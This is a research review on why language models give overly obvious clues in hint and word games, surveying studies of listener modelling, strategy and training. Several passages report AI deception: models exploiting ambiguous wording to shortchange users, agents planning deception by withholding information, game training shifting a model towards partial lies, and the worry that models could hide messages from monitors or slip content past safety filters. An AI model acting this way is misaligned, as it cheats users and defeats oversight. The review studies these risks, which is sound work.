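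*CraftAlign* (2026) lists over-explanation, clichés and stereotyped endings among the things that make AI stories easy to recognise. It scores a story on 304 features of style and narrative and uses the scores to guide a revision. In a human study, this guidance did better than other ways of revising. That result covers all the features together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from explaining less.

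*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes early findings from a study of complete AI-generated novels, in which the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on the prompt, the working method and how the researchers accessed it. The stories in *StoryScope* came from five models given a plain prompt. A writer who asks for restraint and works through several drafts may get something less explicit.

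## Do models misread their listeners, or choose badly?

When GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department", it may have misjudged its guessers, or it may have judged them correctly and still chosen a bad clue. The two explanations predict different results in other experiments. If models misread their listeners, they should predict guesses poorly, and better information about the guessers should improve their clues. If they choose badly, they should predict guesses well but often give clues that they themselves expect to be too easy. More information about the guessers would then change little, while advice on what kind of clue to give might help a lot.

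### Can models find a hidden meaning?

A model that can't interpret other people's hints is unlikely to predict well who will understand its own. Ahuja and colleagues used an evaluation called Historical Allegories to test how well models find hidden meanings. They used an automated pipeline to write fictional stories in two genres, each alluding to one of 27 historical events without naming the event or the people and places involved. They then had six models interpret the stories as a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian. Only the historian's prompt included a request to look for historical connections.

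The table shows how often each model named the right event.

| Model | Critic | Deep reader | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62% | 45% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 26% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 21% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% | 49% |

GPT-5-mini went from 5% unprompted to 63% prompted, so it could work out most of the allegories but rarely did so on its own. Leaving an allegory unidentified isn't always a failure, since a critic can say something sensible about a story of tyranny without naming a particular tyrant. The researchers also say they didn't intend the stories to be very subtle.

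GPT-5's score as a deep reader also rose from 45% to 57% when the prompt included an author's name typical of the country where the event took place. A reader's name of the same kind raised it to 61%. GPT-5 may have improved partly because the names narrowed down the country, rather than because it read the story more perceptively.

These 2025 models could therefore interpret hidden meanings fairly well, and GPT-5 very well. A storyteller's job is harder because she has to predict what somebody else will notice.

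### Are models worse at speaking than at listening?

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared 14 models as listeners and speakers on the same items. The first of three tasks used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker would point out that France has no king, while a listener only had to judge whether someone else's answer rejected the assumption. The second task involved choosing the right small word, as in "the sun" rather than "a sun", and the third involved drawing a logical conclusion.

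Many of the models did better as listeners than as speakers. A model that judged an item correctly couldn't reliably produce a good answer to the same item. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only three older models took the test involving false assumptions.

Some of the gap comes from how the tasks were set up. In the first task, the prompt for listeners spelled out the false assumption, while speakers had to notice it themselves. In the logic task, a listener could be right half the time by guessing "true" or "false", whereas a speaker had to come up with a colour name. The task with small words was fairer, because both roles had two options. Even so, the results are a good reason not to infer from GPT-5's 93% that it can also write a subtle allegory.

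*On the Same Wavelength?* tests speaking more directly, with Wavelength experiments that measure how close listeners get to the speaker's target on the scale. The best models were about as accurate as people when listening, but they could speak better than they did by default, as the paper showed using only a model's own estimates.

They had the model write 32 candidate clues. Then they asked the same model, as a listener, how likely it would be to place each clue at the target. They used this formula to choose a clue:

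S₁(u | s) ∝ S₀(u | s) × L₀(s | u)

Here *s* is the target and *u* is a clue. S₀ is how likely the model is to write that clue by default, and L₀ is how likely the model, as a listener, is to guess the target from it. A clue that the model is likely to write but that suggests the wrong number therefore scores lower than one that suggests the right number.

The table shows how far human listeners' guesses were from the target, on average, when Qwen3 32B wrote the clues.

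| How the clue was chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| Written directly | 15.5 |
| Written after step-by-step reasoning | 14.2 |
| Written directly, then re-weighted | 11.9 |
| Written after reasoning, then re-weighted | 11.6 |
| Written by people | 9.0 |

For a target of 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", Qwen's direct clue was "Jeans", which people placed at 84 on average. After re-weighting, its clue was "Novella", which they placed at 49. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", came closest at 59. People had an advantage in this comparison, because the human clue was the best of several collected for each target.

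This is good evidence for the strategy account. Qwen had a useful listener model but didn't fully use it when it simply wrote a clue. Reasoning step by step helped much less than re-weighting, although Qwen often considered a few alternatives while reasoning. Using more candidates also consistently improved the clues, so part of the problem was that Qwen considered too few.

In Wavelength, though, the ideal clue is an obvious one. Re-weighting would help a Dixit storyteller only if the model could also predict which listeners would disagree, and models were weak at this in the same experiments. The researchers compared each model's range of guesses with the range from 40 people. Even when the averages were close, the models' guesses varied much less.

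A storyteller who thinks listeners hardly ever differ may see no way to give a just-right clue. Suppose each of three guessers has a 60% chance of finding the card from one clue and a 40% chance from a vaguer one. If they vote independently, either clue has a 72% chance of being just right. The storyteller might instead put each guesser's chances at 97% and 3%. She would then expect either clue to be just right only 9% of the time, and would see almost no reason to prefer one to the other. She might even lean towards the easier clue, because an obscure one also lets the other players collect points for their decoys.

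This is a way of misreading listeners that doesn't require underestimating their intelligence. Nobody seems to have tested whether it happens in picture games.

### Can models exploit an ambiguity?

Some models can recognise two readings of a sentence and act on the less obvious one. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the rings. A model could exploit the loophole by handing over just one.

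Llama 3.1 70B did this in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it whether the user wanted one ring or more than one, it answered correctly every time, so it hadn't misunderstood the request. Most of the other models also answered correctly, but many of them, including the versions of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, still gave away more than one object.

A second test used ambiguous rules, such as a tax rate for people who live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity. Without a comma, it isn't clear whether a donor who lives elsewhere has to pay that rate. The researchers paired each case with one in which the two rates were swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing on average. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models that more often switched to the reading that benefited them.

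But giving a good clue takes much more than this. A storyteller has to create an ambiguity and adjust it to the audience, while the model only had to pick a reading of the user's ambiguous words. The models that exploited the word "some" also did it rather mechanically. Llama usually gave away one object, whether it had ten or ten thousand and whether they were cheap or expensive.

GPT-5 may have managed something like this in The Aesopian Author. Ahuja and colleagues report that its few successes came only when it wrote something other than stories. In one setting, where the state was abolishing personal identity, it wrote neutral manuals. The inquisitor took them at face value, while the critic saw them as a parody of the regime. GPT-5 may have planned this, but the critic also found forbidden messages in some of the sincere propaganda, so it may have read more into the manuals than GPT-5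 put there.

### Do models know the right policy?

Models can also explain why subtlety helps. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, had models play five rounds of a word game similar to Undercover, then write themselves a policy for later games. GPT-4o's policy included the advice "Make Your Statements Ambiguous to Avoid Revealing Core Characteristics". Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended vague descriptions that could apply to several things.

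| Model | Games won without a policy | With its own policy | With a policy written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 28% | 41% |

The results are only weak evidence that the models knew what to do and failed to do it, because the gains from their own policies come to one game or less out of 32. Claude won 31% of its games with a policy it had written from the rules alone, before playing, so either its experience made the policy worse or the win rates are very noisy. In a smaller test with reasoning models, o1's win rate fell from 30% without a policy to 20% with its own, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25% to zero.

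GPT-4o's policy may also have been wrong. In the Undercover experiments by Xu and colleagues, civilians won less often when they were always vague, because they couldn't find each other. The more precise human policy was to guess the other side's word and then say something that fitted both. DeepSeek wrote nearly the same advice for itself, but won 28% of its games with it and 41% with the human version. The difference is about four games, too few to show that DeepSeek understood the advice but couldn't follow it.

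Following the policy "be ambiguous" also requires working out how other people will interpret each description, which is the hard part. So a model that states this policy and then gives an obvious clue may have ignored the policy, or may have tried to follow it and misjudged the listeners.

### Do models act on what they know?

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines models' internal activations during games to find out where their decisions go wrong. The models are Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B.

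In the simplest game, a model and an opponent each choose action A or B over several rounds. The payoffs are public, but the model has to infer how often the opponent plays each action. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate these frequencies from the model's activations just before it chose, and called the result the model's internal belief. These internal beliefs were usually more accurate than the estimates the model gave in words when asked.

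The researchers then worked out the best action given each estimate. One of their sample games has these payoffs for the model:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the model predicts that its opponent will play A 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.3 points for playing A and 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.2 for playing B, so it should play B.

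Acting on the internal belief in this way would have scored higher than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers compared the best action with the model's probabilities for both actions. A model that chose the right action with 99% probability would still count as scoring lower. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama got only about a third of the way from random play to perfect play, while acting on its internal beliefs would have taken it almost all the way.

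The models also did poorly with the beliefs they stated in words. When the researchers put the internal beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their actions a good deal but didn't consistently earn more. One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama usually chose A with high probability when A was the better action, but was much less reliable when B was better.

This is the clearest demonstration that a model can have good information about another player and still choose badly. But it doesn't show that the same happens with clues, because the payoff calculation covers only the games with two actions. Sobotka and colleagues also studied The Chameleon, but they had no equally good way to read beliefs about the secret word, and pushing the models towards a different word changed their play no more than chance would.

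The prompt in the simple games also asked for just a letter, which left no room to reason. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly overcame the preference for a particular letter and stated more accurate beliefs. Following its own stated beliefs more closely would have helped GPT-5.4 mini in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. The problem could be much larger for a storyteller, who chooses among an enormous number of possible clues, although extrapolating from three actions to a whole language would be a stretch.

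The models' beliefs were also flawed. When identifying the opponent took two steps of inference instead of one, the probes' accuracy on the larger models fell from above 75% to below 65%. Over a long game, the models updated their beliefs too little in response to new evidence. This probably doesn't explain why GPT-5's clues in Visual Allusions barely changed after it had seen the earlier results, because GPT-5 kept its beliefs in line with new evidence for longer than the open models did.

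### What happens when a signal has no agreed meaning?

In the Cat & Dog game, Alice sees an animal and Bob guesses which it is. They both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which guarantees them 5 points. She can also send a signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but they haven't agreed on what the light means. If Bob has to guess, he will be right half the time, for an average of zero, so Alice should remove the wall.

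*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that many recent models used the light instead. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then concluded that a light usually means a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog. Some models turned the light on for both animals, so it gave Bob no information.

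More capable models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B removed the wall, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, always turned on the light. More reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini worse, but led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Better information about the listener didn't help either. When the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Trusting a copy to share its convention could have been right, but GPT-5.2 turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light couldn't show which animal was there. Agents did consistently take the safe 5 points when the prompt included general principles of coordination. That suggests they could choose well with the right advice,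 although the principles may have supplied some of the reasoning.

Both results only weakly favour the strategy account. Hayler and colleagues point out that a model could fail at Cat & Dog because it can't reason about its partner's beliefs or because it doesn't notice that there is no shared convention, and they think both problems contribute.

This mistake is also the opposite of the one models make in picture games. A speaker who assumes that others share her private associations will give clues that are too hard, so if Gemini had treated its Dixit guessers the way it treated Bob, it would have given many obscure clues. The game with Bob shows that models can badly misjudge how someone will take a signal, but it doesn't explain why their picture clues are too easy.

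### Can models keep quiet?

Models that hint badly may still be able to withhold information. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and could message each other. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. In rounds where the researchers found that an agent had planned to deceive the others, it sent no deceptive message 61% to 93% of the time, depending on the agents' goals. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly carried out their plans by withholding information.

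In some of those rounds, an agent may have dropped its plan. But goals strongly affected how agents deceived. Among competing agents, rounds with planned deception outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one, while among agents with the same goals the ratio was roughly reversed. Competing agents also withdrew from communication and hoarded resources, as you would expect if they were withholding on purpose.

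Staying silent is much easier than giving a subtle clue, because it doesn't require knowing how anyone will interpret the speaker's words. A storyteller has to give a clue that falls between silence and a plain description. In The Chameleon, the closest thing to silence would have been for the whole team to say "history", but none of the older models played this way by default.

### Which account fits the games better?

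Several results from the clue-giving games favour one account over the other.

| Result | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| In Decrypto, most models predicted that Eve would crack codes when she could only guess | Misreading | The predictions were wrong, even after a reminder of what Eve didn't know |
| Llama became vaguer in The Chameleon when steered or told to be cryptic, but still lost | Misreading | It could change its aim, but not pick clues that only its teammates would follow |
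| A longer prompt made small models' Dixit clues less specific | Choosing badly | It contained advice, but no information about the particular guessers |
| Simple word-association programs outplayed language models at Decrypto | Choosing badly | They varied their hints without estimating what Eve would guess |

The Decrypto predictions are the strongest evidence of misreading, and the Wavelength experiment is the strongest evidence of choosing badly. The re-weighted Wavelength clues were better even though the researchers hadn't told the model anything new about its listeners.

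Other results fit both accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer obvious clues when they could remember earlier rounds. They may have learned what the guessers could solve, or they may have already been able to judge that and changed their clues because their approach wasn't scoring. Shared stories also reduced the number of obvious clues, but models often added a detail that made the card easy to identify, like Claude's jellyfish. Claude may have failed to predict that outsiders would recognise the jellyfish, or it may have included it to make sure that its partner did.

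The obvious hints in Decrypto also fit both accounts. A model may have wrongly believed that Eve could see the keywords, or it may not have thought about her at all until the researchers asked.

Models seem both to misread their listeners and to choose clues badly, and the evidence doesn't show which fault matters more in picture games. Their errors about listeners are fairly specific. They have trouble leaving out information that listeners don't have, and they predict more agreement among listeners than people show. They probably often don't use their predictions about listeners when choosing a clue unless something in the task makes them. That would explain why re-weighting and advice can both help, but it remains a guess for the larger reasoning models, because nobody has compared their Dixit clues with their predictions.

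### An experiment that could separate them

A fairly simple experiment could measure each fault separately in a game like Visual Allusions:

1. The storyteller writes several candidate clues for one card.
2. For each clue, it predicts how likely each guesser is to find the card.
3. It chooses one clue to give.
4. The researchers show every candidate, including the rejected ones, to many groups of guessers.

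The fourth step matters because a normal game shows only how guessers voted on the clue the storyteller gave. With votes on all the candidates, researchers could see whether the storyteller had a better clue available. The numbers below are invented and based on three guessers who vote independently.

| Clue | Predicted chance that each guesser finds the card | Actual chance | Predicted chance of being just right | Actual chance of being just right |
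|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Pun | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Allusion | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Mood phrase | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Suppose the storyteller gives the pun. The mood phrase had the best chance of being just right, 0.75. The storyteller predicted that the allusion would do best, but the allusion's actual chance was 0.56, so misreading the guessers lowered the chance by 0.19. Choosing the pun despite that prediction lowered it by another 0.42, to 0.14. In this example, bad choice lowered the chance about twice as much as bad prediction did. If all the candidates had been as easy as the plain description, the main problem would have been a lack of ideas.

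Asking for predictions might improve the choice of clue by making the storyteller think about the guessers. So some storytellers should choose a clue first and make their predictions afterwards, in a separate prompt. If storytellers who predict first give much better clues, the others had a usable listener model but weren't using it. The researchers should also show some storytellers the decoys, because otherwise a wrong prediction could just mean that another player happened to hold a similar card.

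Finally, some storytellers should see the actual chances from the fourth step before they choose. They would no longer have to predict anything, so a wrong listener model couldn't explain their choice. If they mostly picked the mood phrase, better predictions would be enough to fix their clues. If they still gave the pun or the plain description, the cause would have to be something else, such as poor arithmetic or a preference for clear clues that the scoring rule doesn't override.

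## Does training make models plain-spoken, and should that change?

A preference for clear clues could come from training. Developers train chatbots to help the reader, and a helpful answer normally states its point. A model with this habit would give obvious clues in Dixit even if it could predict every vote. Comparing one model's clues for the same cards before and after it was trained as an assistant would test this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

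### Where the habit could come from

Models that handle pictures learn from images paired with text. If most of that text describes the image, a model shown a card will most likely describe it. That would help explain why small models' Dixit clues were so often too specific when they were given only the rules. It can't be the whole explanation, because models also gave away secret words in The Chameleon, which has no pictures.

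*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes two later stages of training. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People who want an answer they can use may well prefer an explicit, complete one, and they rarely have a reason to reward a meaning some readers would miss. We can only guess how much this affects the clues models give.

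Direct evidence on how the same kinds of training affect the understanding of hints is mostly encouraging. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) compared two versions of a Cohere model that differed only in instruction tuning. The tuned version was much better at working out implicatures and beat untuned models more than three times its size. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), larger OLMo-2 models scored above 70% on the same kind of test without instruction tuning, and both instruction tuning and preference training improved models' understanding further.

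So this training doesn't seem to make models worse listeners. If it makes their clues more obvious, that's probably because it changes what they prefer to say. But these tests involve speakers who want the listener to understand, as in most of Grice's examples. A model could get better at the tests without learning anything about hiding a meaning from someone.

Training might also narrow the range of things a model says, leaving it with a few safe kinds of clue. The models' Dixit clues were more uniform than people's, but Kommers and colleagues didn't test versions of the models from before preference training, so their study can't show that training caused the uniformity.

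Clues can also come from a narrow range without being obvious. With the longer prompt, Gemma's clues left about as much doubt as people's. Researchers also tried making Llama's and Qwen3's word choices more random, but the models did no better at The Chameleon.

### Over-description between partners

Models also say too much when they have nothing to hide. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model work together to match pictures of baskets. One copy, the director, described 12 baskets in order, and the other, the matcher, had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. They did this for five rounds with the same baskets. People who repeat a task like this usually settle on short names for the objects, because they can rely on what they have already agreed.

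When a prompt asked the models to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, with only modest reductions from round to round. When another prompt told the director to keep track of its descriptions and shorten them, these figures fell to about 465 and 173. By the last round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and accuracy was still 97.5%.

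GPT-5.5 could therefore be brief, but it didn't infer on its own that the situation called for brevity, as we would expect from a trained habit. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The milder one asked the models to check that they had understood each other and to rephrase when there was confusion, which takes words. Both models are newer than those in Visual Allusions, but older than the strongest models of December 2026.

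Further training can change how much a model says. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), an older model, LLaVA-1.5, initially used an average of 61 tokens to describe an object. The researchers trained it on whether listeners picked the right object, and every method they tried shortened its descriptions. After training on only 200 descriptions that people had judged, it succeeded with human listeners 69% of the time, better than GPT-4o.

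The connection with Dixit is loose. GPT-5's dragon pun gave the card away in only five words, so a short clue isn't necessarily subtle. Longer descriptions can also be unclear. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a finding by Ma and colleagues that models include unnecessary details yet often fail to single out the object. The paper's own remedy is to train the speaker on estimates of where the listener looks while searching.

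Programmers complain of nearly the opposite fault in recent coding agents, which write reports full of undefined labels and shorthand, as if the reader had followed every step. A model that had learned to be clear to everyone wouldn't do this. Perhaps models learn to write for whoever grades them. A grader who has seen the whole record of a coding job doesn't need the shorthand explained, and a grader who compares a clue with its card may reward a close match. That would explain both faults, but it is speculation.

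### What models learn from word games

If training produces the habit, different training might remove it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, followed up the SocialGym tournament by training small and medium-sized Qwen3 models on three of its games. They trained the models on Undercover, Werewolves and Insider, which all have hidden roles, and kept The Chameleon and Spyfall for testing. Each model first imitated the turns of winning players, then played many more games in which its reward depended on whether its side won.

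Imitation training reduced how often Qwen3-4B named the secret word when it played the informed side in The Chameleon, from 90% of its speeches to 28%. In one game the secret was "handball", and the untrained players gave "handball" as their clue three times. After imitation training, their clues included "net" and "court", and the chameleon guessed "basketball" and lost.

Training on wins undid part of this. One player's clue for the same secret became "team sport where you use your hands to pass and shoot". The share of clues that gave the secret word itself rose from 5% to 20%, and also rose in all ten lighter training runs.

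This result comes closest to showing that training can make a model more open even in a game where openness is a disadvantage. A hidden player can't win by guessing a secret word in any of the three training games, and villagers in Werewolves benefit from telling each other what they know. Qwen became more open in Werewolves, and then in The Chameleon too. But He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and Spyfall doesn't fit it well. In that game, the model named the location 8% of the time after training on wins, compared with 14% after imitation.

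Qwen's win rate on the games it hadn't trained on rose from 40% to 54%, even though its Chameleon clues were getting worse by revealing more. Much of the improvement seems to have come from voting, since informed players got better at agreeing on whom to accuse.

Longer training also made Qwen's speech more formulaic. In the training games, the share of speeches that reused a template, such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name, doubled from 9% to 18%. This before-and-after comparison is evidence that training can narrow what a model says, though the training used game rewards rather than human ratings.

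In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also report repetition. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on Who's the Spy, a version of Undercover with three civilians and one undercover player. During testing, they noticed that a model often gave the same or nearly the same description on both of its turns. They added instructions to the prompt to take a new angle each time, such as the thing's form or symbolism, and to avoid calling it a "process" again. They don't report how common the problem was or whether the untrained models had it too, so training may not be the cause.

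Training on this game alone raised the larger model's win rate from 25% to 37%, and the smaller one's from 2% to 33%. These gains are weak evidence of better descriptions. If all four players voted at random and the model was equally likely to have any of the four roles, its side would win 37.5% of the time. The smaller model may mainly have stopped making basic mistakes.

A win or a loss gives a model very little information about which of its words helped. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that Spyfall results stayed fairly flat when they rewarded only the outcome. Rewarding a narrower skill worked better. For example, when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to work out who was on which team in Avalon, another hidden-role game, its accuracy rose from 55% to 78%.

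Training could also reward clues directly. Singh and colleagues trained a captioning model to favour one listener over another by rewarding it for the difference between their scores. *Vision-Zero* (2025) already uses the game Who's the Spy to train models that handle pictures, but the goal is to improve their general performance, not their clues.

### Should developers train models to be subtle?

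The answer depends on what "subtle" means, because the word covers several skills that developers could train separately.

| Skill | Example | Who is supposed to miss the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | An agent buying a car doesn't mention the most its client would pay | Nobody, because the agent leaves the information out |
| Tact | An editor says that a dull chapter "takes a while to get going" | Nobody |
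| Figurative writing | A poet calls old age winter | Nobody in particular |
| Selective signalling | Parents discuss a surprise party in front of their child | The child |

A model that can write figuratively or withhold information may still be bad at giving subtle clues. GLM's clues were more figurative than people's but often too specific. GPT-5.4 agents could withhold information in a simulation, but it didn't require them to give hints.

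Karabag and colleagues want models that can "conceal information without deliberately misleading". AI agents increasingly deal with people and other agents whose interests differ from their user's, and an agent that volunteers everything it knows will get a bad deal. Most research on privacy in language models looks at attackers who try to extract a secret. In The Chameleon, the players gave the secret away in their own clues, so nobody had to extract it. Telling them to be cryptic hardly helped, which suggests that prompting may not be enough.

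The researchers were motivated partly by negotiation, but they tested only The Chameleon. An agent buying a car only has to avoid mentioning its client's limit. Players in The Chameleon also have to prove to their teammates that they know the word, which takes selective signalling. The models' failure at the game therefore doesn't show that they would reveal a client's limit. Even an agent that must prove something to a stranger can often use a password or a digital certificate instead of a hint.

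Others see clear communication as a safety goal in itself, and one that matters more than doing well at Dixit. People can oversee AI systems only if they understand their output, and this matters more as AI takes on work that people can't easily check. Clarity can also make dishonesty easier to spot. If a model's explanations are normally clear, a misleading report is less likely to be just clumsy writing.

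A model can state a falsehood clearly, so if people rate answers for clarity alone, a welcome falsehood may score as well as an unwelcome truth, or better. A model can also be clear with its users while being discreet with others, just as a lawyer can be completely open with a client and say very little to the other side.

Ahuja and colleagues support testing models for subtext but "strongly advocate against" training them to use it. A model that can write text whose meaning only some readers will catch might use the skill to deceive people or get harmful content past a safety filter. Models could also hide messages to each other in text that looks ordinary to the people monitoring them. The researchers also worry that bad behaviour can spread beyond the situation in which a model learned it.

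He and colleagues provide some evidence on whether habits from games spread. They tested Qwen3-4B on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Another model played the human and judged the answers. A partial lie is an answer that conceals or equivocates without stating a falsehood.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
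|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| After imitating winners | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| After 180 updates on wins | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| After 240 updates on wins | 24% | 45% | 31% |

Outright lies fell by half as the model learned to play these games. But after the imitation stage, partial lies mostly replaced the outright ones, and truthful answers did not increase. Users may find partial lies harder to catch, so this shift supports part of Ahuja and colleagues' worry. But these games reward hidden players for deceiving the rest, so training other kinds of subtlety, such as writing better metaphors, might not have this effect.

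The strongest objection to Ahuja and colleagues' advice is that it may not keep selective signalling out of models. Researchers already train models on games with secrets, and any game with automatic scoring can serve as a reward, including the ones Ahuja and colleagues designed for testing. Models may also pick up the skill as they get better at predicting what people know. Still, a developer who avoids training for it directly may gain time to learn how to detect it.

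A narrower experiment would provide evidence on both positions. Researchers could train a model only to withhold what its user wants kept private, then test whether it had also become better at The Aesopian Author or more evasive with its own user. If neither had happened, developers could give agents the discretion that negotiation requires with less risk of teaching them to hide messages from a censor.
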